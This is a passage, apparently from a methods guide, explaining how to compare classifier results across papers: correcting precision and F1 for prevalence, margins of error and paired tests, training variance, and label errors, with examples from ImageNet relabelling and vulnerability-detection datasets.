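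Another way to change a test set's prevalence is to discard examples from one class at random. Siblini and colleagues tried this on a set of card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent, and found that the average over 1,000 random reductions was very close to the result of their formula. A single reduction is less reliable. Brabec and colleagues used an image classifier to find agama lizards in ImageNet, where they appear in one picture in 1,000. They raised the prevalence to 1% by discarding other pictures at random, repeated this 30 times, and found that precision varied noticeably between draws. They advise keeping every example and using the formula.

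The choice of π₀ affects which system ranks first. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that metrics calibrated to a π₀ of 50% ranked models more like ROC-AUC than like the original precision-based metrics. They therefore recommend a π₀ close to the real prevalence when the aim is to preserve the original metric's behavior.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use calibrated F1 to label the parts of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They match each feature to the topic tag that best predicts when it is active, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Ordinary F1 scores are not comparable between tags, because some tags are far more common than others. They set π₀ to 0.001 after trying several values by hand. Calibrated F1 removes the effect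 of prevalence, but in a simulation it was still very erratic when there were only a few dozen positive examples, and Jørgensen and Hansen ignore any tag with fewer than 50 posts.

### When the correction fails

This correction assumes that *R* and *F* would stay the same on the other paper's data. That is true only if positives are equally hard to recognise in both datasets, and negatives are too. Negatives are the bigger worry because researchers often have to choose where to get them, and the most convenient source may supply negatives that are easy to recognise.

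In Gupta's results, one of the programs, which compares three-letter fragments of names, finds 67.3% of the true family links. Its false-positive rate is 0.0% on random pairs of unrelated companies, but 4.6% on unrelated companies that share a distinctive word in their names. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of at least 93% for the random pairs, even allowing for rounding, and 13% for the pairs that share a word. Readers of a paper that tested only on random pairs would not learn that precision could be so much lower.

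The comparison of Papers A and B depends on the same assumption. If Paper A took its legitimate messages from private chats and Paper B took them from real bank alerts, which look much more like fraud, then an equal false-positive rate of 5% would suggest that Paper B's detector is better. A reader therefore needs to know where each paper's legitimate messages came from before restating its scores.

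*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that tests tended to have both a higher recall and a higher false-positive rate where the disease was more common. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant link with prevalence in 8 (35%) of the meta-analyses it examined. Leeflang and colleagues think the mix of patients is a likely cause. For example, a specialist clinic sees more people with the disease than a family doctor does. Its cases may be more advanced and so easier to detect, while its patients without the disease often have similar symptoms.

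*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence in pooled data from 23 meta-analyses. Prevalence in Papers A and B differs by 45 points. If fraud detection followed even the low end of the reported range, which is only a guess, Paper A's false-positive rate would drop from 5% to 0.5% at Paper B's prevalence, and its precision there would be 0.90 instead of 0.49.

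The announcement detector's recall also varied, at 0.90 on Federal Reserve meetings and 0.66 on the dates for inflation figures. Huang and colleagues used the second value in their prediction. An outsider would have had only the average recall from the first two sets, and with that the formula would have given about 0.20 instead of 0.177. That is still close to the measured 0.183, and far better than carrying over a precision of 0.955.

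A very low *F* causes a different problem. It is estimated from only a few errors, so a few more or fewer can change the restated precision considerably. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a false-positive rate of 0.1% measured on 10,000 negatives, which is ten false positives. With a recall of 60%, the restated precision at a prevalence of 0.1% is 0.38. It would be 0.55 if the system had made five false positives and 0.29 if it had made fifteen.

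The threshold also matters, because a team that tests on balanced data can use a lower one than a team that tests on data where fraud is rare. A restated F1 keeps the original threshold, so it may understate how well the first team's detector could do after retuning.

### When a paper reports too little

Many papers leave out one of the numbers that the formula needs. If recall is missing, precision and prevalence are enough to restate precision, though not F1. Express each as odds, meaning the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. Then

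new precision odds = old precision odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

Paper A's precision odds are 900 to 50, or 18. Its prevalence odds are 1, and they would be 1/19 at 5% prevalence. The new precision odds are 18 × 1/19 = 18/19, which again gives a precision of 0.486.

If the prevalence is missing, the description of the dataset may give the class sizes. Failing that, a reader can rearrange the accuracy formula:

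π = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity).

Prevalence can be worked out from accuracy, recall and specificity only if recall and specificity are far apart. Baygin and colleagues show that an accuracy of 0.83, a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 imply a prevalence between 13% and 27%, while values of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90 are compatible with any prevalence. Readers can also use the formula to find some mistakes, since accuracy must always lie between recall and specificity.

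When a paper reports only F1 and prevalence, readers can estimate its F1 at another prevalence only as a range. Paper B's F1 of 0.63 at 5% prevalence could come from a detector that catches 46% of fraud with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of it with a false-positive rate of about 6%. At 50% prevalence, the first would have an F1 of 0.63 and the second 0.97. Paper A's 0.92 falls inside that range, so these figures don't show which detector is better. A score from Paper A below 0.63 or above 0.97 would have, provided the two sets of messages were equally hard.

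A reader can conclude much less from accuracy alone. They can check whether it beats the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, but they can't rank the two papers without asking the authors for their counts.

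## Allowing for the size of the test set and the training set

Even when two scores refer to the same kind of data at the same prevalence, the gap between them may be luck. A detector that is right about 90% of all messages might score 91% on one sample and 88% on another, and its scores vary more when the samples are small. The standard error measures this variation. For accuracy it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

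where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of test examples. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so that distance is the usual margin of error. At an accuracy of 90%, the margins are:

| Test set | Examples | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI, the smallest GLUE task | 146 | ±4.9 |
| A test set of 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 |
| ImageNet's validation set | 50,000 | ±0.26 |

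Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. These margins apply to accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents, not to accuracy on its own fixed questions.

### Recall depends on the number of positives

For recall, *n* is the number of positive examples, because recall is calculated only from those. With 50 positives, a recall of 90% has a margin of ±8.3 points, whether the whole test set has 100 messages or 100,000. For precision, *n* is the number of flagged examples.

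Paper B tested on ten times as many messages as Paper A, but both had 1,000 fraudulent ones, so the margin on recall is ±1.9 points in both. Paper B's extra messages narrow only the margin on the false-positive rate, which is ±0.3 points instead of Paper A's ±1.4. This margin affects the correction for prevalence. Paper A's precision, restated for 5% prevalence, was 0.486, but given the margin on its false-positive rate it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the range for precision is no wider than the larger of two ratios, the margin on recall divided by recall and the margin on the false-positive rate divided by that rate.

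Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that a team needs 145 positive examples to measure a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points, and 562 to measure it to within 2.5. If 1% of messages are fraudulent, the team would have to label about 14,500 messages to find 145 positives.

### When the simple formula fails

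The formula works poorly when there are few examples or when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a detector catches all 50 of 50 frauds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean its recall is certainly perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In Anglin's simulations with high scores and fewer than 50 examples, that figure was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

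Both studies found that the Wilson interval is more reliable. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is roughly the score that the system would have if the test set had four more examples, two right and two wrong. For 45 frauds caught out of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, while the simple formula gives 82% to 98%. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

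F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple share of a fixed number of examples. Researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and after thousands of repetitions report the middle 95% of the results. Anglin and Bowyer and colleagues both found that these intervals tend to be too narrow when the test set is small. To correct this, Anglin adds one imaginary example to each of the four counts before resampling. Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian method that generates thousands of plausible sets of true rates from the four counts and computes F1 for each. This method gives an F1 of 0.92 ± 0.01 for Paper A and 0.63 ± 0.02 for Paper B. Paper B has the wider margin despite its larger test set because most of its messages are true negatives, which F1 ignores.

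All these methods assume that the examples are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was three times as large. A rough correction is to multiply the standard error by

√(1 + ρ(*B* − 1)),

where *B* is the average number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If fraud messages came in batches of ten from the same sender and ρ were 0.1, the margin would be 38% wider.

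### Testing two systems on the same examples

Suppose that one system scores 90.0% on 1,000 examples and another scores 87.5%. If they had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

which is 1.4 points here. The difference is therefore 2.5 ± 2.8 points, and the systems may be equally good.

Now suppose that both systems had the same 1,000 examples, with these results:

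| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First system right | 855 | 45 |
| First system wrong | 20 | 80 |

The accuracies are the same as before, but the margin is smaller. If *b* is the number of examples that only the first system got right and *c* the number that only the second got right, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 45 and *c* = 20, this gives 0.8 points, so the difference is 2.5 ± 1.6 points and the first system is probably better.

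Pairing narrows the margin because the systems get many of the same examples wrong. With separate test sets, one system may score lower just because its examples were harder. On a shared test set, hard examples lower both scores, so they have little effect on the difference. Here the systems had 80 errors in common, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if their errors were unrelated. To get a margin of ±1.6 points from separate test sets, each team would need about 3,100 examples.

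McNemar's test uses only the 65 examples on which the systems disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and each system would win about half. The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 24²/65 = 8.9.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

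When there are few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 test cases, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and makes one new one. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.039. With two new errors instead of one, it would be 0.11, so a gain of 30 points on 20 cases would not be significant.

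### Two papers that used the same test set

Papers usually report accuracies but not *b* and *c*. If we know only the accuracies, 90.0% and 87.5%, the margin could be anything from ±1.0 to ±2.9 points, depending on how much the errors overlap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models question by question and found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For our two systems, this gives a margin of ±1.9 points.

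Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference is 4 ± 4.1 points. With Wang's approximation it is 4 ± 2.9, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on questions of this kind. Readers don't need the approximation when a paper publishes the result for each question, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does for all 19 of its models.

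A test set can also be too small to detect a gap reliably. For an 80% chance of finding a true gap δ at the 5% level, a team needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *V*/δ²

examples, where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on one example. In the example above, *V* is 0.064, so a true gap of 2.5 points requires about 810 shared examples. With separate test sets, each would need about 2,500.

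Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this standard to two public rankings of language models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs of models were compared on too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten still fell short, and 6 did when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject. A benchmark that falls short would often miss a gap that small, so the result does not show that the models are equal. For the typical pair on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

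The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. Among 20 comparisons of equally good systems, one on average will look significant at the 5% level. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that only 28 of 46 studies made their threshold stricter to allow for this.

### Asking a model the same question again

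Language models often answer the same question differently each time, which adds to the uncertainty. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times and the team averages the results, the squared standard error of its score is

(variance between questions + variance between answers/*K*) / *n*.

Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the second term of the variance. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. In that example, further repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

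Scores vary most between runs when the test is small. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets of maths problems. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was 5 to 15 points. It was highest on two competition sets with 30 and 40 problems, where one answer moves the score by about 3 points. On the 30-problem set, the gains that several recent papers reported over one small model were within that model's variation between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 10 runs.

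Averaging and pairing work well together. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Comparison of two models | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 2–4 |

A reader should also check what a paper's margin of error covers. If a team runs a model ten times on the same questions and reports the spread of the scores, the margin leaves out how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. Wang criticises the published margins for Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this omission. Another mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent examples, which makes the margin too small.

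### Training the system again

Training involves chance too. Most methods start from random settings and use the training examples in random order, both set by a number called the seed, so two systems trained with the same method can differ in quality. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, NQ, the pairs differed significantly more often than chance in the choice of questions would explain. On another, HellaSwag, they did so less often. A significant McNemar result therefore shows that one trained system is better than another, but another training run might have reversed the order.

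Detecting a difference between two systems can take many training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of software agent in a simulated grid world and estimates that detecting a 5-point gap would take 43 training seeds. Testing each trained agent three times instead of once would lower that only to 36, because most of the variation comes from training. Yet in the audit of software defect prediction, the most common number of repetitions was one.

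The runs also have to be independent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 125 language models that came from only 25 pretraining runs, each followed by five rounds of further training. The study takes one model from each pretraining run to avoid counting related models as independent.

The choice of training examples also makes scores vary. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compares five tests and recommends McNemar's test for methods that researchers can train only once. For methods they can train ten times, it recommends splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other, which also measures the effect of the training examples. It warns against using the separate-sets formula to compare learning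 methods, because in some situations the formula too often gives a significant result when there is no real difference. A reader with two papers and two test sets has little else to use, but should treat a barely significant result with suspicion.

### How often papers report a margin

Most papers on language-model benchmarks give no margin of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced such benchmarks, and only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anglin informally searched psychology articles that used language models to classify text and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. Published margins may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors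 from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a paper gives no margin, readers can usually work out a minimum from the score and the number of examples.

### Training-set size

A method trained on ten times as much data may score higher for that reason alone. A larger test set does not correct for this, and neither does a shared one unless its rules also require the same training data. GLUE's training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, and its rules allow outside data. For the largest task, Wang and colleagues recommend another collection of 550,000 examples as additional training data.

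A learning curve shows how much the extra data matters. To make one, researchers train the same method on increasing amounts of data and score each version on the same test set. The error rate usually falls quickly at first and then levels off, often roughly following

error = *a* + *b* × *m*^(−*c*),

where *m* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *b* and *c* describe how fast the rest disappears. Here are invented curves for two fraud-detection methods:

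| Training messages | Accuracy of Method X | Accuracy of Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| 5,000 | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| 50,000 | 96.2% | 95.7% |

If one paper trained Method X on 5,000 messages and another trained Method Y on 50,000, the published scores would be 94.3% and 95.7%. Method Y would seem better by 1.4 points, although Method X is better at every size in the table. A reader with only Method X's curve could still see that ten times the data improves Method X by 1.9 points, more than the gap between the papers.

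The best control is to train both methods on the same examples. If that is impossible, researchers can cut the larger training set down to the size of the smaller one, preferably several times at random, since one small sample may be unusually good or bad. They should also retune each method at the new size, because settings that suit 50,000 examples may not suit 5,000. The ranking can change with the amount of data, and a complex method may lose on 5,000 examples but win on 50,000, so the most useful comparison is at the amount the reader expects to have.

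## Comparing how the answers were labelled

The formulas so far treat every test label as correct. In practice, a person or a program chose each label, and two papers can differ in what their labels mean, who or what assigned them, and how many are wrong. If the labels mean different things, the tasks are different too, while wrong labels change only the score, usually lowering it but sometimes raising it.

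| Difference | What to find in each paper |
|---|---|
| Meaning | The list of classes, and what the authors did with borderline cases |
| Source | Whether experts, paid workers, users or a program assigned the labels, how many people judged each example, and what happened when they disagreed |
| Error rate | Whether anyone rechecked a sample of the labels, and how large that sample was |

### What the labels mean

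RTE, one of the nine GLUE tasks, tests whether a system can tell if one text follows from another. Wang and colleagues assembled it from the data of several annual contests, some of which used three classes: entailment (the first text supports the second), contradiction (the first rules out the second) and neutral, or "unknown" (the first does neither). They merged contradiction and neutral into one class, "not entailment". MNLI, a larger GLUE task of the same kind, keeps all three classes.

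Merging classes raises the score that a system can get by guessing. Random guesses are right half the time with two equally common classes and a third of the time with three. An accuracy of 60% is therefore 10 points better than guessing on RTE, which has two classes, but about 27 points better on MNLI, which has three.

The organisers of the 2009 contest scored many of the entries both ways. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, list the results, including these four:

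| Entry | Accuracy, three classes | Accuracy, two classes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAIC (the winner) | 68.3% | 73.5% | 5.2 |
| AUEBNLP1 | 57.0% | 61.3% | 4.3 |
| cswhu1 | 52.2% | 63.3% | 11.2 |
| Siel_091 | 46.0% | 60.8% | 14.8 |

Merging contradiction and unknown into one class raises a system's score by the share of all text pairs on which it confused the two, because those mistakes no longer count. Systems made this mistake at different rates, so the merger also changed their ranking. AUEBNLP1 scored 4.8 points higher than cswhu1 with three classes but 2.0 points lower with two.

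When one fraud paper separates scams from misleading sales offers and another groups them together as fraud, a reader can compare the two only on the coarser classes, fraud and not fraud. If the first paper reports its results class by class, the reader can merge the scam and sales-offer classes and work out a two-class score. The second paper's score can't be split into the finer classes, because it doesn't record which scams were mistaken for misleading offers or the other way round.

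### Who or what assigned the labels

Papers that use the same classes may still have very different labellers. In the 2009 contest, the organisers kept a text pair only if three annotators agreed on its label, and they discarded about a quarter of the pairs as a result. The remaining pairs are clearer than ordinary text, so systems probably scored higher than they would have with the disputed pairs included.

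Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, compared three sets of labels for the same 80,476 emails. The organisers of a spam-filter evaluation had carefully produced one set, and the other two came from web users who had volunteered to sort the messages. Each set of volunteer labels differed from the organisers' on 6.9% of the emails, so a filter that agreed with the organisers every time would score 93.1% against either set of volunteer labels.

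If we take the organisers' labels as correct, the volunteers called 10.5% of the legitimate emails spam but only 4.2% of the spam legitimate. They also tended to mislabel the same emails. Both sets of volunteers' labels were wrong on 1.8% of the emails, about four times the share expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. These patterns matter for the correction below because a system can learn them.

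### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose that a task has two classes, that a system's true accuracy is *a* and that the label error rate is *e*. The scoring program counts an answer as correct in two cases. Either the answer and the label are both right, or both are wrong, since with two classes a wrong answer always matches a wrong label. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes,

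measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

| Label error rate | Measured accuracy when *a* = 95% | Measured accuracy when *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

If one paper reports 88.4% on labels with 2% errors and another reports 86.0% on labels with 10% errors, the second system is the better one, by 95% to 90%. A reader who knows *e* can recover the true accuracy with

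*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

On a shared test set, *e* is the same for every system, so under this assumption wrong labels do not change the systems' ranking, but they shrink each gap between scores to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. In the table, a true gap of 5 points becomes a measured gap of 4 when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

Wrong labels also make a test set less informative. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied how many examples with error-prone labels are worth one example with a perfect label. When accuracy is corrected for label errors, its standard error is the usual standard error divided by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the label error rate. For a system with a true accuracy of 95%, one perfectly labelled example is worth about 1.4 examples at a label error rate of 2% and about four at 10%.

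With more than two classes, a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label, so measured accuracy is close to *a*(1 − *e*), where *a* is the true accuracy and *e* is the label error rate. A system that is right 95% of the time on 1,000 classes would have a measured accuracy of about 85.5% if 10% of the labels were wrong.

Label errors can lower F1 far more than accuracy when positives are rare. If a test set has 10,000 messages, 100 of them fraudulent, and 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, then 2 frauds are labelled as legitimate and 198 legitimate messages are labelled as fraud. A perfect detector flags the 100 real frauds, which include only 98 of the 296 messages labelled as fraud. Its measured accuracy is 98%, but its measured recall is 33% and its F1 is 0.49. A low F1 on a test set with few positives may therefore be due more to label errors than to the detector.

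### When a system learns the labellers' mistakes

The correction fails if a system tends to make the same mistakes as the labellers. Write *x* for the share of examples on which the system and the label are both wrong. With two classes,

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*x*.

The measured score is higher than the true one whenever *x* is more than half of *e*, that is, when the system reproduces more than half of the wrong labels. At a label error rate of 10%, a system with a true accuracy of 90% that reproduces eight out of ten wrong labels would score 96%. A better system, with a true accuracy of 95% and mistakes unrelated to the label errors, would score 86%.

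Without knowing *x*, a reader can only put limits on a score. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5%. Against labels with 6% errors, its measured error rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. The measured rate for a filter with a true error rate of 1.0% could be from 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured error rate.

Systems can learn consistent labelling mistakes, though not random ones, because the training and test labels usually come from the same people or the same rule. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found signs of such learning. ImageNet's makers had searched for pictures of one class at a time, so a photograph of a desk could be labelled "desktop computer", "monitor" or "desk", depending on which search had found it.

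Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet pictures, allowing several correct answers per picture. They then asked how often a model would match the original label if it chose at random among the correct answers. On pictures originally labelled "desktop computer", such a model would match 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of the day, matched 71.1% of the time. It had evidently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's procedure was likely to have recorded.

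This helped the newer models most. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models in the study, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

A perfect system cannot score above 1 − *e*, so a higher score means that the system has learned some of the labelling mistakes or that the estimate of *e* is too high.

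### Ten test sets in 2021

Before 2021, most research on wrong labels dealt with training data, and researchers usually trusted test labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the team first looked for labels that were likely to be wrong. For each dataset, a classifier estimated the probability of every class for examples it had not trained on. The team used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many examples, starting with those whose label looked least likely compared with the best alternative. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than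 three of the five workers chose it.

About half of the flagged labels (51%) were wrong. The average label error rate was therefore at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These figures are minimums because workers checked only flagged examples. On ImageNet, the flagged errors made up 5.8% of the labels. Experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures and found that 16% of those labels were wrong, which raised the estimated error rate to nearly 20%.

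When Northcutt and colleagues corrected labels in the ImageNet test set, the order of 34 models hardly changed on the test set as a whole, but it nearly reversed on the pictures whose labels they had corrected. On those pictures, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. They calculate that ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

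That reversal probably overstates the advantage of small models. ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet pictures, and a picture counted as corrected only when the workers accepted ResNet-50's alternative label. The subset therefore favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. The finding that larger models reproduce more of the wrong labels fits Beyer and colleagues' result, but the size of the effect on an ordinary set of mislabelled pictures is less certain.

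### ImageNet's labels in 2026

A team in Prague has since relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). The team trained seven annotators and gave them groups of related classes, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. The annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once. They could consult suggestions from several AI models, and they revised the guidelines as new problems came up. A second round of checking is still under way, but the team expects only small changes.

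About 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show no ImageNet class. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label.

Other estimates of ImageNet's label error rate differ, partly because they count different things:

| Source of the estimate | Share wrong | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, flagged pictures only | 5.8% | Most workers did not choose the original label alone |
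| Northcutt and colleagues, with expert review | nearly 20% | The same, so a picture that fits two labels counts as an error |
| Volkov and colleagues | about 12% | The original label is not among the valid ones |
| Beyer and colleagues' labels | 15.7% | The original label is not among those that raters accepted |

Leaving out the pictures that fit two labels lowers the expert figure from nearly 20% to about 9%. The 15.7% comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which compared the two complete relabellings. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the pictures. Even after two large projects, then, *e* for ImageNet is uncertain by several points, and so is any true accuracy calculated from it.

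Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models, including these:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| SigLIP2-g | image–text model | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 |
| EffNetV2 | supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| DINOv3 | supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 |
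| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 |

Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, gained 5 to 6 points, while supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2. Supervised models probably gained less because they had already learned how the original labellers chose, so the old labels had lowered their scores less. On pictures whose only valid label differs from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Some of the language models' gain may come from the second round of checking, when annotators saw suggestions from models of this kind.

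A score on the new labels is not comparable with the ImageNet scores of the past decade. The new scoring accepts any valid label, treats near-identical classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same, and leaves out the 1,886 pictures with no valid class. A reader who compared GPT-5.4's 77.6% on the new labels with an old paper's 75% would conclude that GPT-5.4 is better, although it scores only 72.5% on the original labels. The ranking of models can also change. EffNetV2 is slightly ahead of SigLIP2-g on the original labels and slightly behind it on the new ones.

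Wrong labels are a bigger problem in test sets made up of examples that models get wrong. A model that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is scored as wrong, so the selection keeps mislabelled pictures along with hard ones. Guo checked the 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 supervised models all missed and found that 61% of those he could judge had a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test set of this type, 32% of the pictures from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring the pictures from ImageNet with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. In ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures after the models had failed, about 10% of the labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

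### One model with F1 scores of 68% and 3%

Two test sets often differ in their labels and in several other ways at once, so the cause of a gap in scores is hard to find. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied systems that decide whether a function (a self-contained piece of a program) has a security flaw. They compared BigVul, a popular dataset, with PrimeVul, their own new dataset.

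BigVul takes its labels from commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to code. If a commit fixes a security flaw, BigVul labels every function the commit changed as vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up other functions in the same commit. PrimeVul has stricter rules. It labels a function as vulnerable if the commit changed only that function, or if the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database names the function. A function also qualifies if the entry names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

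The team trained and tested StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |

Accuracy rose slightly while F1 collapsed, because nearly all the functions are harmless and the model called nearly all of them harmless. Training on PrimeVul recovered 15 points of F1 and left a gap of 50. The two datasets differ in at least four ways that could explain it:

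| | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable that really are | 25% | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule |
| Vulnerable test functions that also occur in the training data | 12.7% | 0% |
| Prevalence in the test set | 4.1% to 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Split | random | by date, with the newest code in the test set |

The paper does not report the prevalence in BigVul's test set, so the range comes from the accuracy and F1 of the five models that Ding and colleagues tested on it. PrimeVul's label accuracy is also approximate, because reviewers checked only 50 functions for each rule. For 46 correct labels out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 81% to 97%.

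Prevalence in the test set explains little of the gap. The retrained model's recall on PrimeVul, calculated from the published scores, is about 12%, which keeps F1 below 22% at any prevalence. A shortage of vulnerable functions in the training data could still have made the model rarely flag functions as vulnerable. To test this, Ding and colleagues trained another model with a penalty up to 40 times as high for mistakes on vulnerable functions, and its F1 improved only marginally.

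Exact duplicates cannot explain most of the gap either. Even if StarCoder2 got every duplicated function in BigVul right, removing them would lower its F1 only from 68% to between 63% and 65%. The random split may still have helped it, because programmers often fix the same flaw in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training data and others in the test set.

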